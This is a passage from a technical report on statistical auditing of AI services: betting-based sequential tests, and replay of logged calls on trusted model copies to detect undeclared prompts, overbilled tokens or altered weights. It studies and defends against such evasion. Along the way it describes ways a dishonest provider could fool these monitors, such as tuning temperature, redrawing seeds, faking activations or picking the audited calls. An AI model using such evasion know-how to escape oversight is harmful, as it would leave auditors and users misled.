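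Their proof compares the information the auditor collects with the information the test requires. Each probe supplies, on average, 0.082 nats of information for telling the two distributions apart. The test eventually rejects with a probability of 100% if the instruction is active and at most 5% if it isn't. Separating 100% from 5% takes ln 20 = 3.00 nats, and processing the answers can't add information. The auditor therefore needs at least 36.4 probes on average, however the test uses the answers. The example's betting test needs at most 40.5, so a better test of this kind could save only about four probes.

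The limit applies to one yes-or-no feature of one question. An auditor can save probes by picking a question, or a feature of the answers, on which the hidden input has a stronger effect. The limit also assumes that the test must always detect the shift eventually, so an auditor who accepts some missed detections can stop sooner.

### Wald's test with two boundaries

When nothing is hidden, the evidence in the betting test dwindles, but the test has no rule for stopping in that case. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, introduced in 1945, uses the same ratio of probabilities but adds a lower boundary. If the evidence falls to that boundary, the auditor stops and accepts the null hypothesis.

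Wald set the boundaries from the two error rates. For an alpha of 5% and a 10% chance of a missed detection, they are:

upper boundary = (1 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 18

lower boundary = 0.10 / (1 − 0.05) = 0.105

Every sequence of answers that reaches the upper boundary is at least 18 times more likely with the instruction than without it. If the test rejects 90% of the time when the instruction is active, it rejects at most 90%/18 = 5% of the time when nothing is hidden. The boundaries are approximate because of overshoot, so an auditor who wants a strict guarantee can use 20 instead of 18. Five B's in a row reach the lower boundary.

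| Test of 50% against 70%, alpha 5% | Average probes if the shift is real | Average probes if nothing is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of probes, 10% missed | 50 | 50 |
| Wald's test, 10% missed | 29 | 23 |
| Betting test, no missed detections in the long run | 36 | No limit, unless the auditor sets a budget |

On average, Wald's test saves about 40% of the probes if the instruction is active and more than half if it isn't, although a single run can take more than 50 probes. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer probes on average in either case.

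To get this saving from Wald's test, the auditor must fix the stopping rule in advance and stop on reaching the lower boundary. An auditor who reaches that boundary but continues testing with an upper boundary of 18 loses the 5% guarantee. Ramdas and colleagues contrast this with tests based on e-processes, which don't require the auditor to commit to a stopping rule, so an old audit can resume when more money arrives.

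The proof of optimality also covers only the two distributions in the test. Suppose the instruction raises the rate of A to 60%, but the auditor has set the factors for 70%. The average gain per probe is then slightly negative, and Wald's test takes about 38 probes on average and misses the instruction about 58% of the time. When the test stops at the lower boundary, the auditor has evidence against a shift to 70%, but not against every hidden input. An instruction that lowers the rate of A would also drive the evidence down, and the auditor would mistake this for support for the null hypothesis.

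Removing the lower boundary doesn't solve this problem. If the real rate is 55%, an auditor who bets on 70% has at most a 21% chance of ever rejecting the null hypothesis, even with unlimited probes. Underestimating the effect is less dangerous. If the real rate is 90%, the same bet takes about 12 probes, compared with about 8 for a bet on 90%.

### Betting on an unknown shift

An auditor rarely knows what a hidden input does or how strongly. Before each probe, the auditor can instead estimate the probability of A from earlier answers only, and use that estimate in place of 0.7. The false alarm rate stays at or below alpha even if the estimates are bad, because a bet at fair odds is still fair when the auditor fixes it before seeing the answer.

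One simple estimate is (number of A's so far + 1) / (number of probes so far + 2). It begins at 1/2, so the first factor is 1 and the first answer does not change the evidence. If that answer is A, the estimate becomes 2/3, and the next factor is 1.33 for A or 0.67 for B. If the first eight answers are identical, whether all A or all B, the evidence reaches 28.4 and the test stops. Without the added 1 and 2, the estimate after one A would be 100%, and a single B would then reduce the evidence to 0.

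The auditor could also spread the initial unit of money across many bets, one for each possible rate of A, and leave each share on its own bet. The total is an average of test martingales, so it is also a test martingale. As the answers come in, the bets near the true rate grow to make up most of the total. If the auditor spreads the money evenly over all rates between 0% and 100%, the result is exactly the same as with the simple estimate above.

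The table shows roughly how many probes each of three ways of betting would need if the share of A stayed at its real rate throughout the test.

| Real rate of A | Bet set for the real rate | Bet set for 70% | Bet that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36 | Never | 60 |
| 60% | 149 | Never | 280 |
| 70% | 36 | 36 | 60 |
| 90% | 8 | 12 | 13 |

An auditor who doesn't know the size of the shift needs 60% to 90% more probes in these cases. Spreading the money out lets the auditor detect effects in both directions and avoid a bet that can lose money even when the null hypothesis is false. An auditor with a good guess of the size can put more of the money near it and spread out the rest.

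The same approach works when the auditor has no reference distribution but can compare two streams of outputs. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built a test of whether a model gives two groups of people the same average score. After each pair of scores, which lie between 0 and 1, the evidence is multiplied by

1 + stake × (score from group 0 − score from group 1)

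If the averages are equal, the expected factor is 1 for any stake. The stake starts at zero, and an optimisation method adjusts it after every pair, keeping it between −1/2 and 1/2 so that no single result can bankrupt the auditor. If the averages differ by Δ, the average stopping time is provably at most of the order of (1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²·alpha)). If Δ were known, the Δ² inside the logarithm would disappear. An auditor could use the same formula to compare the rates of cautionary notes in two accounts.

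When the shift is unknown, some extra probes are unavoidable. Agrawal and colleagues considered tests that must eventually detect every shift, however small. As shifts approach zero, such tests need at least on the order of (1/D) × log log(1/D) probes for nearly all of those shifts, where D is the divergence. The double logarithm grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice. It is still below 3 for a shift from 50% to 50.1%.

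Ramdas worked out when one test can achieve the best possible growth rate against every alternative at once. There must be a countable list of bets that comes as close as desired to the best rate for every alternative. This condition is stricter than the one for eventually detecting every violation, but it still holds when the auditor has an exact reference distribution for a model's answers. In principle, a single test could detect any hidden input that changes the answers to a prompt, and could do so almost as quickly as a test designed for that input. This result applies in the limit as alpha becomes very small, and the theorem doesn't specify how many probes the test needs for learning first.

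### When the budget runs out

If the money for probes runs out when the evidence is at 12, the auditor can't reject the null hypothesis but can publish the figure. Anyone who gets funding later can continue from 12 by multiplying in new factors, instead of starting again from 1 and wasting the earlier evidence.

If testing ends before the evidence is strong enough to reject, Chugg and colleagues allow one final check. The auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects if the evidence is at least U/alpha. With evidence of 12 and an alpha of 5%, this happens 60% of the time. The overall false alarm rate still doesn't exceed 5%, provided the auditor draws only once and then stops for good. This recovers some detections that a limited budget would otherwise miss, but an accusation that depends on a random draw could be hard to defend to the company concerned.

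### Measured savings in a privacy audit

Researchers have measured such savings in audits of other properties. The audit closest in form to a test for hidden inputs checks differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the distribution of a system's outputs. Its null hypothesis replaces H with that record and allows the output distributions to differ slightly, within limits set by two parameters, epsilon and delta. When epsilon is 0.01, the record may change the probability of any result by about 1%, plus delta.

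In *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025) ran each system repeatedly on two datasets, one with an extra record. Their test uses past outputs to learn a function that separates the two streams of outputs, and to learn how much to bet that the difference will be larger than the privacy guarantee permits. They tried it on six programs that calculate an average and add random noise. Two met the guarantee, and four had errors such as using the exact number of records where the guarantee required a noisy count.

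González and colleagues tested each program 20 times, with an alpha of 5% and, at an epsilon of 0.01, a maximum of 2,000 observations. The test never rejected either of the correct programs. It rejected three of the faulty programs in every run, after averages of 192, 264 and 331 observations. It rejected the fourth in 85% of runs, after an average of 1,139 observations in those runs. An earlier test with a fixed sample size had failed to detect two of the four errors with 500,000 observations. González and colleagues summarise the improvement as a reduction from 50,000 samples to a few hundred.

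Early stopping can't explain a reduction that large. Even Wald's test, which no other test can beat on average, only cuts the number of probes from 50 to 29. Part of the reduction comes from a tighter link that González and colleagues proved between the quantity they measure and the privacy guarantee, which would have made a fixed-size test more powerful too. Another part arises because auditors who don't know the size of an effect tend to choose samples that are far too large. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026) reports that privacy audits commonly use 100 to 1,000 times the theoretical minimum. A sequential test avoids this waste by adapting to the size of the effect, so the saving depends heavily on how much the auditor would otherwise have overestimated the sample size needed.

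At an epsilon of 0.1 and a maximum of 5,000 observations, the test caught the most difficult of the four errors in only 5% of runs. For much looser guarantees, with an epsilon above about 0.6, the measured and permitted differences both approach their maximum, and the test needs a very large number of samples. Kutta and colleagues used a more detailed definition of privacy and a different kind of sequential test, and needed only about 10% to 25% as many samples in some of the same settings. They warn that this doesn't make their method better in general, because the two methods test different properties.

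Stopping early matters most when each observation takes a lot of computation. González and colleagues also audited a method for training models privately, for which a fixed-size test would usually require at least one full training run. With access to the internal calculations, their test detected a version without privacy protection after about 60 observations on average, well before training ended. They repeated this experiment only five times.

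### An audit of token counts

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) applies a betting test to language models. Providers usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model produces in one step. The same text can be divided into different numbers of tokens, so if a model produces "Morocco" as a single token, a dishonest provider could bill it as three and the customer would still see the same word.

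The auditor in this design has access to the model's probabilities and uses them to estimate how many tokens the model would produce on average for the text in question. After each answer, the evidence is multiplied by

1 + stake × (reported tokens − estimated tokens)

If the provider is honest, the expected difference is zero and the bet is fair. The auditor's estimates only need to be correct on average, and the auditor doesn't need to know how the provider might be cheating. A test for hidden inputs could likewise compare just one feature of the live answers, such as their length, with its average under the reference distribution.

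The researchers simulated providers of three small open models from the Llama, Ministral and Gemma families, and drew questions at random from 4,000 real user prompts. Each audit had an alpha of 5% and ended after at most 100 answers. In 150 audits of an honest provider for each model, the test raised no false alarms. Dishonest providers split up to one, two or three tokens in each answer, and the test caught them in fewer than about 70 answers. For the Llama model the stake was 0.07, so one extra token multiplied the evidence by 1.07, and 45 answers in a row with exactly one extra token each would have been enough to catch the provider.

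The guarantee requires that no factor can be negative, which limits the size of the stake. Artola Velasco and colleagues used 400 answers from an honest provider to find the largest stake that would have kept every factor positive, then set the stake at 90% of that. They checked that no factor was negative in their experiments either, but an unusually short answer in a real audit could still produce a negative one.

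Small overcharges are harder to catch, partly because a fixed stake can be too large for them. If token counts vary a lot and the overcharge is slight, the losses on short answers outweigh the gains, and the evidence can shrink even though the provider is cheating. This is the same problem as betting on 70% when the real rate is 55%. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that a test whose stake shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of answers eventually catches any steady overcharge, however small, but their experiments used fixed stakes.

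Larger overcharges can also escape this audit. In a follow-up, *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a provider could over-report by 50.85% without detection. They concluded that an audit needs evidence the provider doesn't control.

Some newer audits still fix the number of queries in advance. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes a test for inflated token counts that sends each question twice, once as written and once with a harmless request to set out the reasoning. The test uses 20 questions by default, and the researchers had to repeat the evaluation with 1 to 50 questions to see how the number affected the results. An auditor with a valid bet for each pair of answers could instead stop when the evidence was strong enough.

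## Replaying logged calls against a trusted reference

The bets in the previous section need a reference distribution, and the most direct way to get one is to replay logged calls on a trusted copy of the model. Because the copy receives only what is in the log, replay can reveal even an instruction that the provider adds to every call.

Researchers developed replay mainly to catch providers that run a cheaper or faulty version of a model, and servers that attackers have taken over. An undeclared prompt should also cause a mismatch between the logged output and the trusted copy's output, but there is very little direct evidence of how well replay detects one.

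### What the log must contain and how a replay works

The log must include everything that determines the reference distribution. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed. The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and filters that exclude the least likely ones. The software generates all the random draws for a call from the seed, which is a number, so anyone with the same seed and sampling software can reproduce them. The auditor also needs the exact token sequence of the full context, including the formatting that a chat system puts around each message.

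The replay itself has four steps:

1. The auditor joins the recorded input and the recorded output and runs them through the copy in a single pass.
2. At every position in the output, the copy calculates a raw score for each possible next token, given all the text before it.
3. The auditor recreates the random draws from the seed and works out which token the copy would have picked at each position.
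4. The auditor compares these tokens with the logged ones and combines the results into a score for the call.

In a replay, the copy always continues from the logged words, so a mismatch at one position doesn't cause more at later ones. If the copy wrote its own answer, one different word would change everything after it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "the cat sat on" in one run and "the cat sat beside" in the other. The single pass is also more efficient, because computers can process all positions of an existing text in parallel, which typically gives three to five times the throughput of writing a new one.

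The simplest score is the share of tokens that match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, also measures how far off each mismatch is. The sampling software they studied adds a random number to each token's raw score and picks the token with the highest total. If the copy's choice has a total of 5.3 and the logged token has 5.2, a tiny rounding difference could have reversed their order, but rounding is a poor explanation if the logged token has 1.3. Token-DiFR records the gap between the two totals, capped so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate the result.

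### What the seed adds

In the invented example from the earlier sections, an unrecorded instruction raises the share of answers with a cautionary note from 50% to 70%. Suppose one random draw between 0 and 1 decides whether an answer has a note. The copy adds a note when the draw is below 0.5, and the live system adds one when it is below 0.7. An auditor who has the seed knows each draw, and finds a mismatch whenever the draw falls between 0.5 and 0.7, which happens in 20% of calls. If replays always matched when no input was withheld, a single mismatch would prove that one had been, and the auditor would find a mismatch after five calls on average. Without the seed, the auditor sees only that notes are more common than the log predicts, and needs at least 36 calls.

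Karvonen and colleagues compared Token-DiFR with a check that doesn't use the seed. This check calculates cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the logged tokens are on average under the copy's probabilities. It needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, such as weights stored at lower precision.

A provider can also easily fool the cross-entropy check. Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, which slightly raised the average surprise the copy assigned to its answers. They then lowered the temperature until that average returned to normal. The cross-entropy check did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate. Many different texts have the same average surprise, but with a known seed, usually only one token is correct at each position.

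Outsiders often can't get the seed, but they can send queries at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score and there are no random draws to reproduce. But a dishonest provider could handle temperature-zero queries correctly and treat all others differently.

### Why honest replays differ

Even with the right seed and an honest log, a replay doesn't always reproduce the logged output. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would give 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) would give 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, how the provider splits the work among chips, and the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation. It also depends on how many other requests are in the batch. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token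 through only some parts of the network, the other requests can also affect which parts process a token. The rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks.

The effect on whole answers can be large. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. They also showed that batch-invariant kernels can remove much of this variation. These kernels do the arithmetic the same way whatever else is in the batch, so the results are identical as long as the model, software and chip stay the same.

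Rinberg and colleagues measured the variation in a commercial service by asking OpenAI's 4o-mini for 1,000 answers to one prompt, always with the same seed. They combined the answers into a tree that branches wherever answers with the same beginning continue differently. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%.

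Newer systems can avoid the differences under controlled conditions. *CoRun* (2026) ran 32 prompts alone and then in a batch of 32, on three models, and got identical tokens and probabilities, with at most eight output tokens per prompt. *EigenAI* (2026) reports bit-identical results across 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip (Nvidia's H100). The raw scores differed by about one part in ten million between an H100 and the older A100.

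Differences between chips are a problem for auditors who require an exact match. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) reports that honest output generated on one type of Nvidia chip failed the check when replayed on another. The paper concludes that the provider and everyone who checks its work need the same hardware and software. An auditor without an identical machine has to allow for some mismatches.

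Karvonen and colleagues measured what share of tokens to expect to match in a replay. They compared several hundred thousand tokens per configuration from three small open models with the output of a trusted copy of each model, which ran on an H200 chip and used the recorded seed. The table gives the share of tokens that matched exactly.

| How the provider ran the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
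|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same setup as the copy | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Honest, different chip or work split across chips | 99% | 99% | 97–98% |
| Honest, different inference software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Stored intermediate results rounded to 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

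The last row is high because one token is often far more likely than all the others, and the model then picks it regardless of the random draw. As a result, only a minority of positions give the auditor any evidence.

In the last column, an honest provider with different software matches the copy less often than a provider that rounds its intermediate results. Any threshold on the match rate that passes the honest provider therefore also passes the one that rounds. Karvonen and colleagues argue that users must decide which differences are acceptable. They left the different software out of their main results for this model because its effect was as large as that of the rounding.

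### Faults that replay has detected

To test Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts, each up to 512 tokens long. They averaged the scores over batches of different sizes and tried to separate faulty batches from honest ones. This was hardest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, partly because the honest batches came from several types of hardware. The table gives the test's accuracy for this model with false alarms kept below 1%, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

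| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results rounded to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The main claim in *DiFR* is an accuracy above 0.999 in detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. That figure averages over all possible false alarm rates, including ones too high to support an accusation. At false alarm rates below 1%, which matter more to an auditor, the accuracy is 0.98. The temperature change became detectable within a few thousand tokens when the auditor and the provider used the same hardware and software.

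Detection also depends on how an auditor combines token scores. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the software choose randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Token-DiFR failed to detect this bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B when they used the usual average. When they counted only the largest gaps, it separated faulty from honest batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

They also tested a second method, Activation-DiFR, which needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The provider saves a compressed sample of the model's internal activity for each token, and the auditor compares it with the copy's. A match doesn't show that the model wrote the text, because a dishonest provider could produce an answer some other way, run the finished text through the correct model, and submit the activity from that run. This would also conceal a hidden instruction, because the provider could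 leave it out of the second run.

Rinberg and colleagues studied exact token matching and refined versions of it as a way to limit how much stolen data an attacker controlling a server could hide in ordinary answers. They generated answers to 500 prompts with each of four open models and calculated how much freedom the check would leave the attacker to choose tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity for hidden data. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the introduction.

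About 0.1% of correctly generated tokens in the Qwen3-30B-A3B experiments received the worst possible score. If such tokens occurred independently, a correctly generated answer of 500 tokens would contain at least one 39% of the time, so a single token with that score is weak evidence. The method became slightly less accurate with prompts of several thousand tokens, which are common for coding assistants and other agents.

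### The missing experiment with an undeclared prompt

None of these controlled experiments tested an undeclared prompt. Karvonen and colleagues changed the weights, precision, seed, temperature and sampling code. Rinberg and colleagues introduced no faults. Chong and colleagues tested detection of altered passages only by simulating which passages a checker would happen to select.

The closest evidence comes from a small audit of five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public in November 2025. Karvonen and colleagues sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and replayed about 500,000 output tokens per company. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision copy, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of a version with 8-bit weights, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. The researchers checked Cerebras and DeepInfra by hand and found that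 both used an older chat format with an older system prompt.

The audit suggests that an unexpected system prompt can raise the replay score. But the researchers identified the prompt by inspection, after the scores showed some difference. They thought the format and the prompt probably explained much of the gap, but did not separate them from other causes such as lower precision.

The number of tokens needed to detect a hidden instruction is therefore unknown, and the figures for rounded weights may be a poor guide. Rounding slightly disturbs every token, whereas an instruction may change only a few, because the copy predicts each token from the logged answer so far. For example, an instruction in Claude Code limited final responses to 100 words. Once an answer has begun tersely, the copy will assign more probability to terse sentences, even without the instruction. The largest mismatches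 may come at the first few words and where the answer stops. An average over all tokens would dilute them, so a score based on the largest gaps might work better. Researchers could easily test this by adding a known instruction to every call and counting the replays until the test rejects.

### From scores to running evidence

Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds for batches of a fixed size. An auditor could instead turn each replay result into a factor, as with the bets in the previous section. None of the replay studies described here does this, and the figures below are calculated rather than measured.

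Suppose that tests on trusted machines show that honest replays disagree with the log about the cautionary note in at most 1% of calls. With the hidden instruction, they disagree in 20%. The auditor multiplies the evidence by one of two factors after each replay:

factor for a mismatch = 0.20 / 0.01 = 20

factor for a match = 0.80 / 0.99 = 0.81

The average factor is 1 if the honest mismatch rate is exactly 1%, and below 1 if the rate is lower. The running product is therefore a test supermartingale, and the auditor can reject the null hypothesis once it reaches 20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. A mismatch on the first call is enough to reject. If the first mismatch comes later, the matches before it have reduced the evidence, so the auditor needs at least one more mismatch. When the instruction is active, the test takes about 10 calls on average, compared with 36 to 41 without the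 seed.

For longer answers, the auditor can use a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of mismatched tokens, and multiply the evidence by

1 + stake × (score − honest limit)

The honest limit is the highest average score an honest provider could have. The factor can't be negative as long as the stake is at most 1 divided by this limit. Calls served with 4-bit weights typically have 8% mismatched tokens. With a limit of 2% and a stake of 10, each such call gives a factor of 1.6, and seven in a row would be enough to reject.

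Using one score per call is safer than one factor per token. Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything before it, and honest mismatches may cluster in passages where the model has many plausible ways to continue. A limit on the mismatch rate that holds on average over an answer could then fail at individual tokens.

### When the copy is wrong

The guarantee holds only if honest replays disagree in at most 1% of calls. If they disagree in 3%, because the provider's chips differ from those in the calibration, the average factor is about 1.4 and the bet favours the auditor even though nothing is hidden. The chance of a false alarm is then more than 10% instead of at most 5%. If they disagree in 10%, a false alarm is certain in the long run.

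Small differences in software can cause this. Rinberg and colleagues report that some inference software, such as Ollama, skips the random draw when its filters leave only one possible token. If the auditor's software makes the draw anyway, the two programs use different random numbers for later tokens. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them, causes a similar problem. For one common version, the log would have to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token at the end. Karvonen and colleagues proposed a way to check such logs but didn't test it.

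An auditor can guard against these errors by calibrating on several honest setups and using the worst of them as the limit. This makes the test slower. In the example, raising the honest limit from 1% to 5% increases the average to at least 21 calls. A higher limit also hides small effects, such as that of the temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The auditor has to choose how much mismatch to treat as harmless.

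Even a correct rejection shows only that the live system differs from the copy. A provider that rounds its weights to save memory fails the same test as one that adds an instruction. The auditor needs other evidence to distinguish the two cases, such as a replay with the suspected instruction added.

### Who chooses the calls

If the provider chooses which calls the auditor replays, it can hand over only those that will pass. The false alarm rate stays at or below alpha, but the auditor is unlikely to detect anything. A provider that can predict which calls the auditor will choose can also evade detection by leaving the hidden instruction out of those calls.

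Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a log that nobody can alter afterwards and a secret random choice of calls. The provider must commit to the log, for example by publishing the latest hash in its hash chain, before the auditor draws the calls. Random choice also helps to keep the bets fair. If an honest provider's mismatches cluster on one server or in one busy hour, an auditor who works through the log in order could meet many in a row. When each call is a fresh random draw from the whole log, the expected mismatch rate is the same every time.

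The auditor shouldn't select calls by their answers either. An auditor who replays only the calls that led to complaints about cautionary notes will find notes in nearly all of them, whether or not any input was withheld from the logs.

Random selection works less well when hidden inputs affect few calls. If 1% of calls are affected, 460 random draws give a 99% chance of including at least one, as Rinberg and colleagues calculate. But the auditor also has to recognise the affected call, which in the example produces a mismatch only one time in five, while 460 honest calls with a 1% mismatch rate produce four or five mismatches. If the provider adds the instruction to 1% of calls, the overall mismatch rate rises only from 1% to 1.19%, and the auditor needs about 17,000 replays on average to detect the change.

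When answers are long, the auditor can save computing time by replaying random passages. Chong and colleagues needed 32 seconds to generate an answer of 792 tokens and 2.6 seconds to regenerate its last 50. If someone has altered 2 of the 20 passages in an answer, ten checkers who each pick one passage at random together have a 65% chance of finding an alteration, or 88% if they each pick two. These figures assume that a checker always recognises an altered passage, which requires exact replay.

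Replay also depends on an accurate record of the output. A provider could send the user one answer and log another that fits the recorded inputs, and the logged answer would pass. An auditor who sends queries can check for this by comparing the answers received with the log. For calls from other users, somebody has to compare the log with what those users received.

The seed needs similar protection. Suppose a provider wants more cautionary notes and draws a new seed once whenever the first answer lacks a note. This raises the share of answers with a note from 50% to 75%. The provider logs only the last seed, so every call replays exactly, although the answers depend on a rule that the log omits. Rinberg and colleagues rule this out by requiring a trusted source of seeds that the provider can't choose or redraw. Without such a source, the auditor can add a check that ignores the seed. This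 check would show that notes are too common. The auditor can run both checks on the same replays by splitting the imaginary money between them.

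## Changing the hidden input on purpose

A replay on a trusted copy can raise a false alarm if the copy differs from the live system. An auditor who can set the suspected hidden input doesn't need a copy. The auditor sends the same logged inputs to the live system with the hidden input on or off, and tests whether the answers differ.

A provider could let auditors change the hidden input by offering a test account with a switch for stored memory, or a private version of the service that runs with or without one line of the system prompt.

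### Tossing a coin before each probe

The experiment repeats four steps:

1. The auditor fixes the logged inputs X, for example one question with its settings.
2. A coin toss decides whether the hidden input H is on or off.
3. The auditor sends the probe in a fresh session and records the answer Y.
4. The auditor updates the evidence, then stops or tosses again.

The coin toss keeps the auditor from mistaking unrelated changes for an effect of H. Suppose the auditor sent all the probes with the instruction in the morning and all those without it in the afternoon. If the provider updated the model at noon, the answers would differ even if the instruction had no effect. With a fresh toss before each probe, the update can't favour one setting, because the result of the toss can't be predicted from anything in the system.

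Fresh sessions make the effect easier to detect. If the system remembers earlier probes, an instruction from one probe may still affect the next, even when the switch is off, which makes the two sets of answers more alike. This doesn't cause false alarms, because the next toss is still random.

The coin also avoids Shah and Peters's impossibility result, because the auditor knows the distribution of H given X, which is the Model-X condition. That condition is usually an assumption, but Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, point out that it is sometimes known to be true. In a randomised clinical trial, for example, the researchers set the probability of each treatment. The auditor is in the same position, with the hidden input as the treatment and the answer as the outcome.

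However, a provider could supply a switch that does nothing, and the test would then miss any dependence on H. The auditor can check that the switch works by setting H to an instruction with an obvious effect, such as "answer in French". This check isn't conclusive, because a dishonest provider could let the obvious instruction through and block the others.

### Betting on the coin

Grünwald and colleagues turned the Model-X condition into a bet. Let q(y|h) be the auditor's guess at the probability of answer y when the hidden input is h. After each probe, the auditor multiplies the evidence by

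factor = q(Y|H) / average of q(Y|h) over the coin's possible results h

If the null hypothesis is true, the answer contains no information about the coin, so each result of a fair toss still has probability one half given the answer. The expected numerator, given the answer, is therefore the average of q(Y|h) over both results, which is the denominator. The bet is fair because the expected factor is 1.

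This argument doesn't use the real probabilities of the answers. Even if the guess q is badly wrong, the false alarm rate stays at or below alpha, as long as the auditor fixes q before seeing the answer.

In the running example, the rate of cautionary notes is 70% with the instruction and 50% without it. With a fair coin the average is 60%, which gives these factors:

| Answer | Instruction on | Instruction off |
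|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17 | 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 |
| No note | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 |

The two factors in each row average 1, so the bet is fair whatever the system's usual rate of notes is. If the instruction has this effect, the evidence grows on average. With the instruction on, the logarithm of the factor averages 0.7 × 0.154 − 0.3 × 0.288 = 0.0216. With it off, the average is 0.5 × 0.223 − 0.5 × 0.182 = 0.0204. The growth rate is the mean of the two, 0.021 nats per probe.

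That figure equals the conditional mutual information, I(Y;H|X), when q is correct. Grünwald and colleagues proved that no other e-value grows faster against a given alternative. At an alpha of 5%, dividing ln 20 = 3.00 by 0.021 gives an average of about 143 probes. Overshoot puts the true average between 143 and 153.

An auditor who knew the reference distribution needed only about 36 probes, because every answer came from the system with the instruction and could be compared with a known rate of 50%. Here the auditor has to learn the rate without the instruction from the experiment. Each setting's rate is only 10 percentage points from the average of 60%, half the earlier difference, so the test needs roughly four times as many probes.

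The coin needn't be fair. If the instruction could harm real users, the auditor might switch it on in only 10% of probes. The average number of probes then rises from 143 to about 403, but only about 40 of them include the instruction, compared with about 71 under a fair coin. Grünwald and colleagues show that the bet also remains valid if the odds change during the test in response to earlier results, as in clinical trials that adjust the odds of each treatment based on how earlier patients responded.

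With a fair coin, the auditor also needs at least five probes for the evidence to reach 20, even if every answer reveals the setting perfectly. This is because no factor can exceed 2, since the denominator includes half of the numerator. Any such test has the same minimum, because a guesser with no information would call four tosses correctly one time in 16, or 6.25%, which is more than the 5% that the auditor allows.

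Some hidden inputs have many possible values. An auditor might pick one of 10,000 stored memories at random for each probe, and calculating q for all of them could take a lot of computation. Grünwald and colleagues show that the auditor can average q over a smaller sample of other values, as long as the average also includes the value actually used. Leaving that value out makes the bet unfair. If the auditor in the running example divided q for the real toss by q for one extra simulated toss, the expected factor would be about 1.05 with nothing hidden, and repeated probes would eventually produce false alarms.

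### Learning what to look for

The auditor rarely knows how a hidden input changes the answers. For a yes-or-no feature of the answers, the auditor can use past probes to estimate the feature's rate under each setting of the hidden input. Grünwald and colleagues developed a version of the test that uses logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The test controls the false alarm rate even if that model is wrong. If the model is right, the probability of detecting any dependence approaches 100% as the number of probes grows.

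For whole answers, estimating q means giving a probability to every possible text. The theorem allows any nonnegative function of the logged input, hidden input and answer in place of q, so the auditor can take an easier route and train a classifier on earlier probes to guess from the text whether the instruction was on. With a fair coin, the factor is twice the probability that the classifier gave to the correct setting. A classifier that has learned nothing gives 50% each time and leaves the evidence unchanged. A probability of 80% for the correct setting multiplies the evidence by 1.6, and a probability of 20% multiplies it by 0.4. The auditor should cap the classifier's confidence below 100%, so that one wrong guess can't reduce the evidence to zero.

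*Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (Shaer, Maman and Romano, 2022) trains a model to predict the answer from the logged inputs and the hidden input H. After each probe, the software draws a dummy value of H from the same distribution as the real one, without looking at the answer. The auditor bets that the model will predict the answer better with the real value than with the dummy. If the answer doesn't depend on H, the two values are interchangeable and the bet favors neither side. The model learns from each probe after the bet, so all the data eventually contribute to training.

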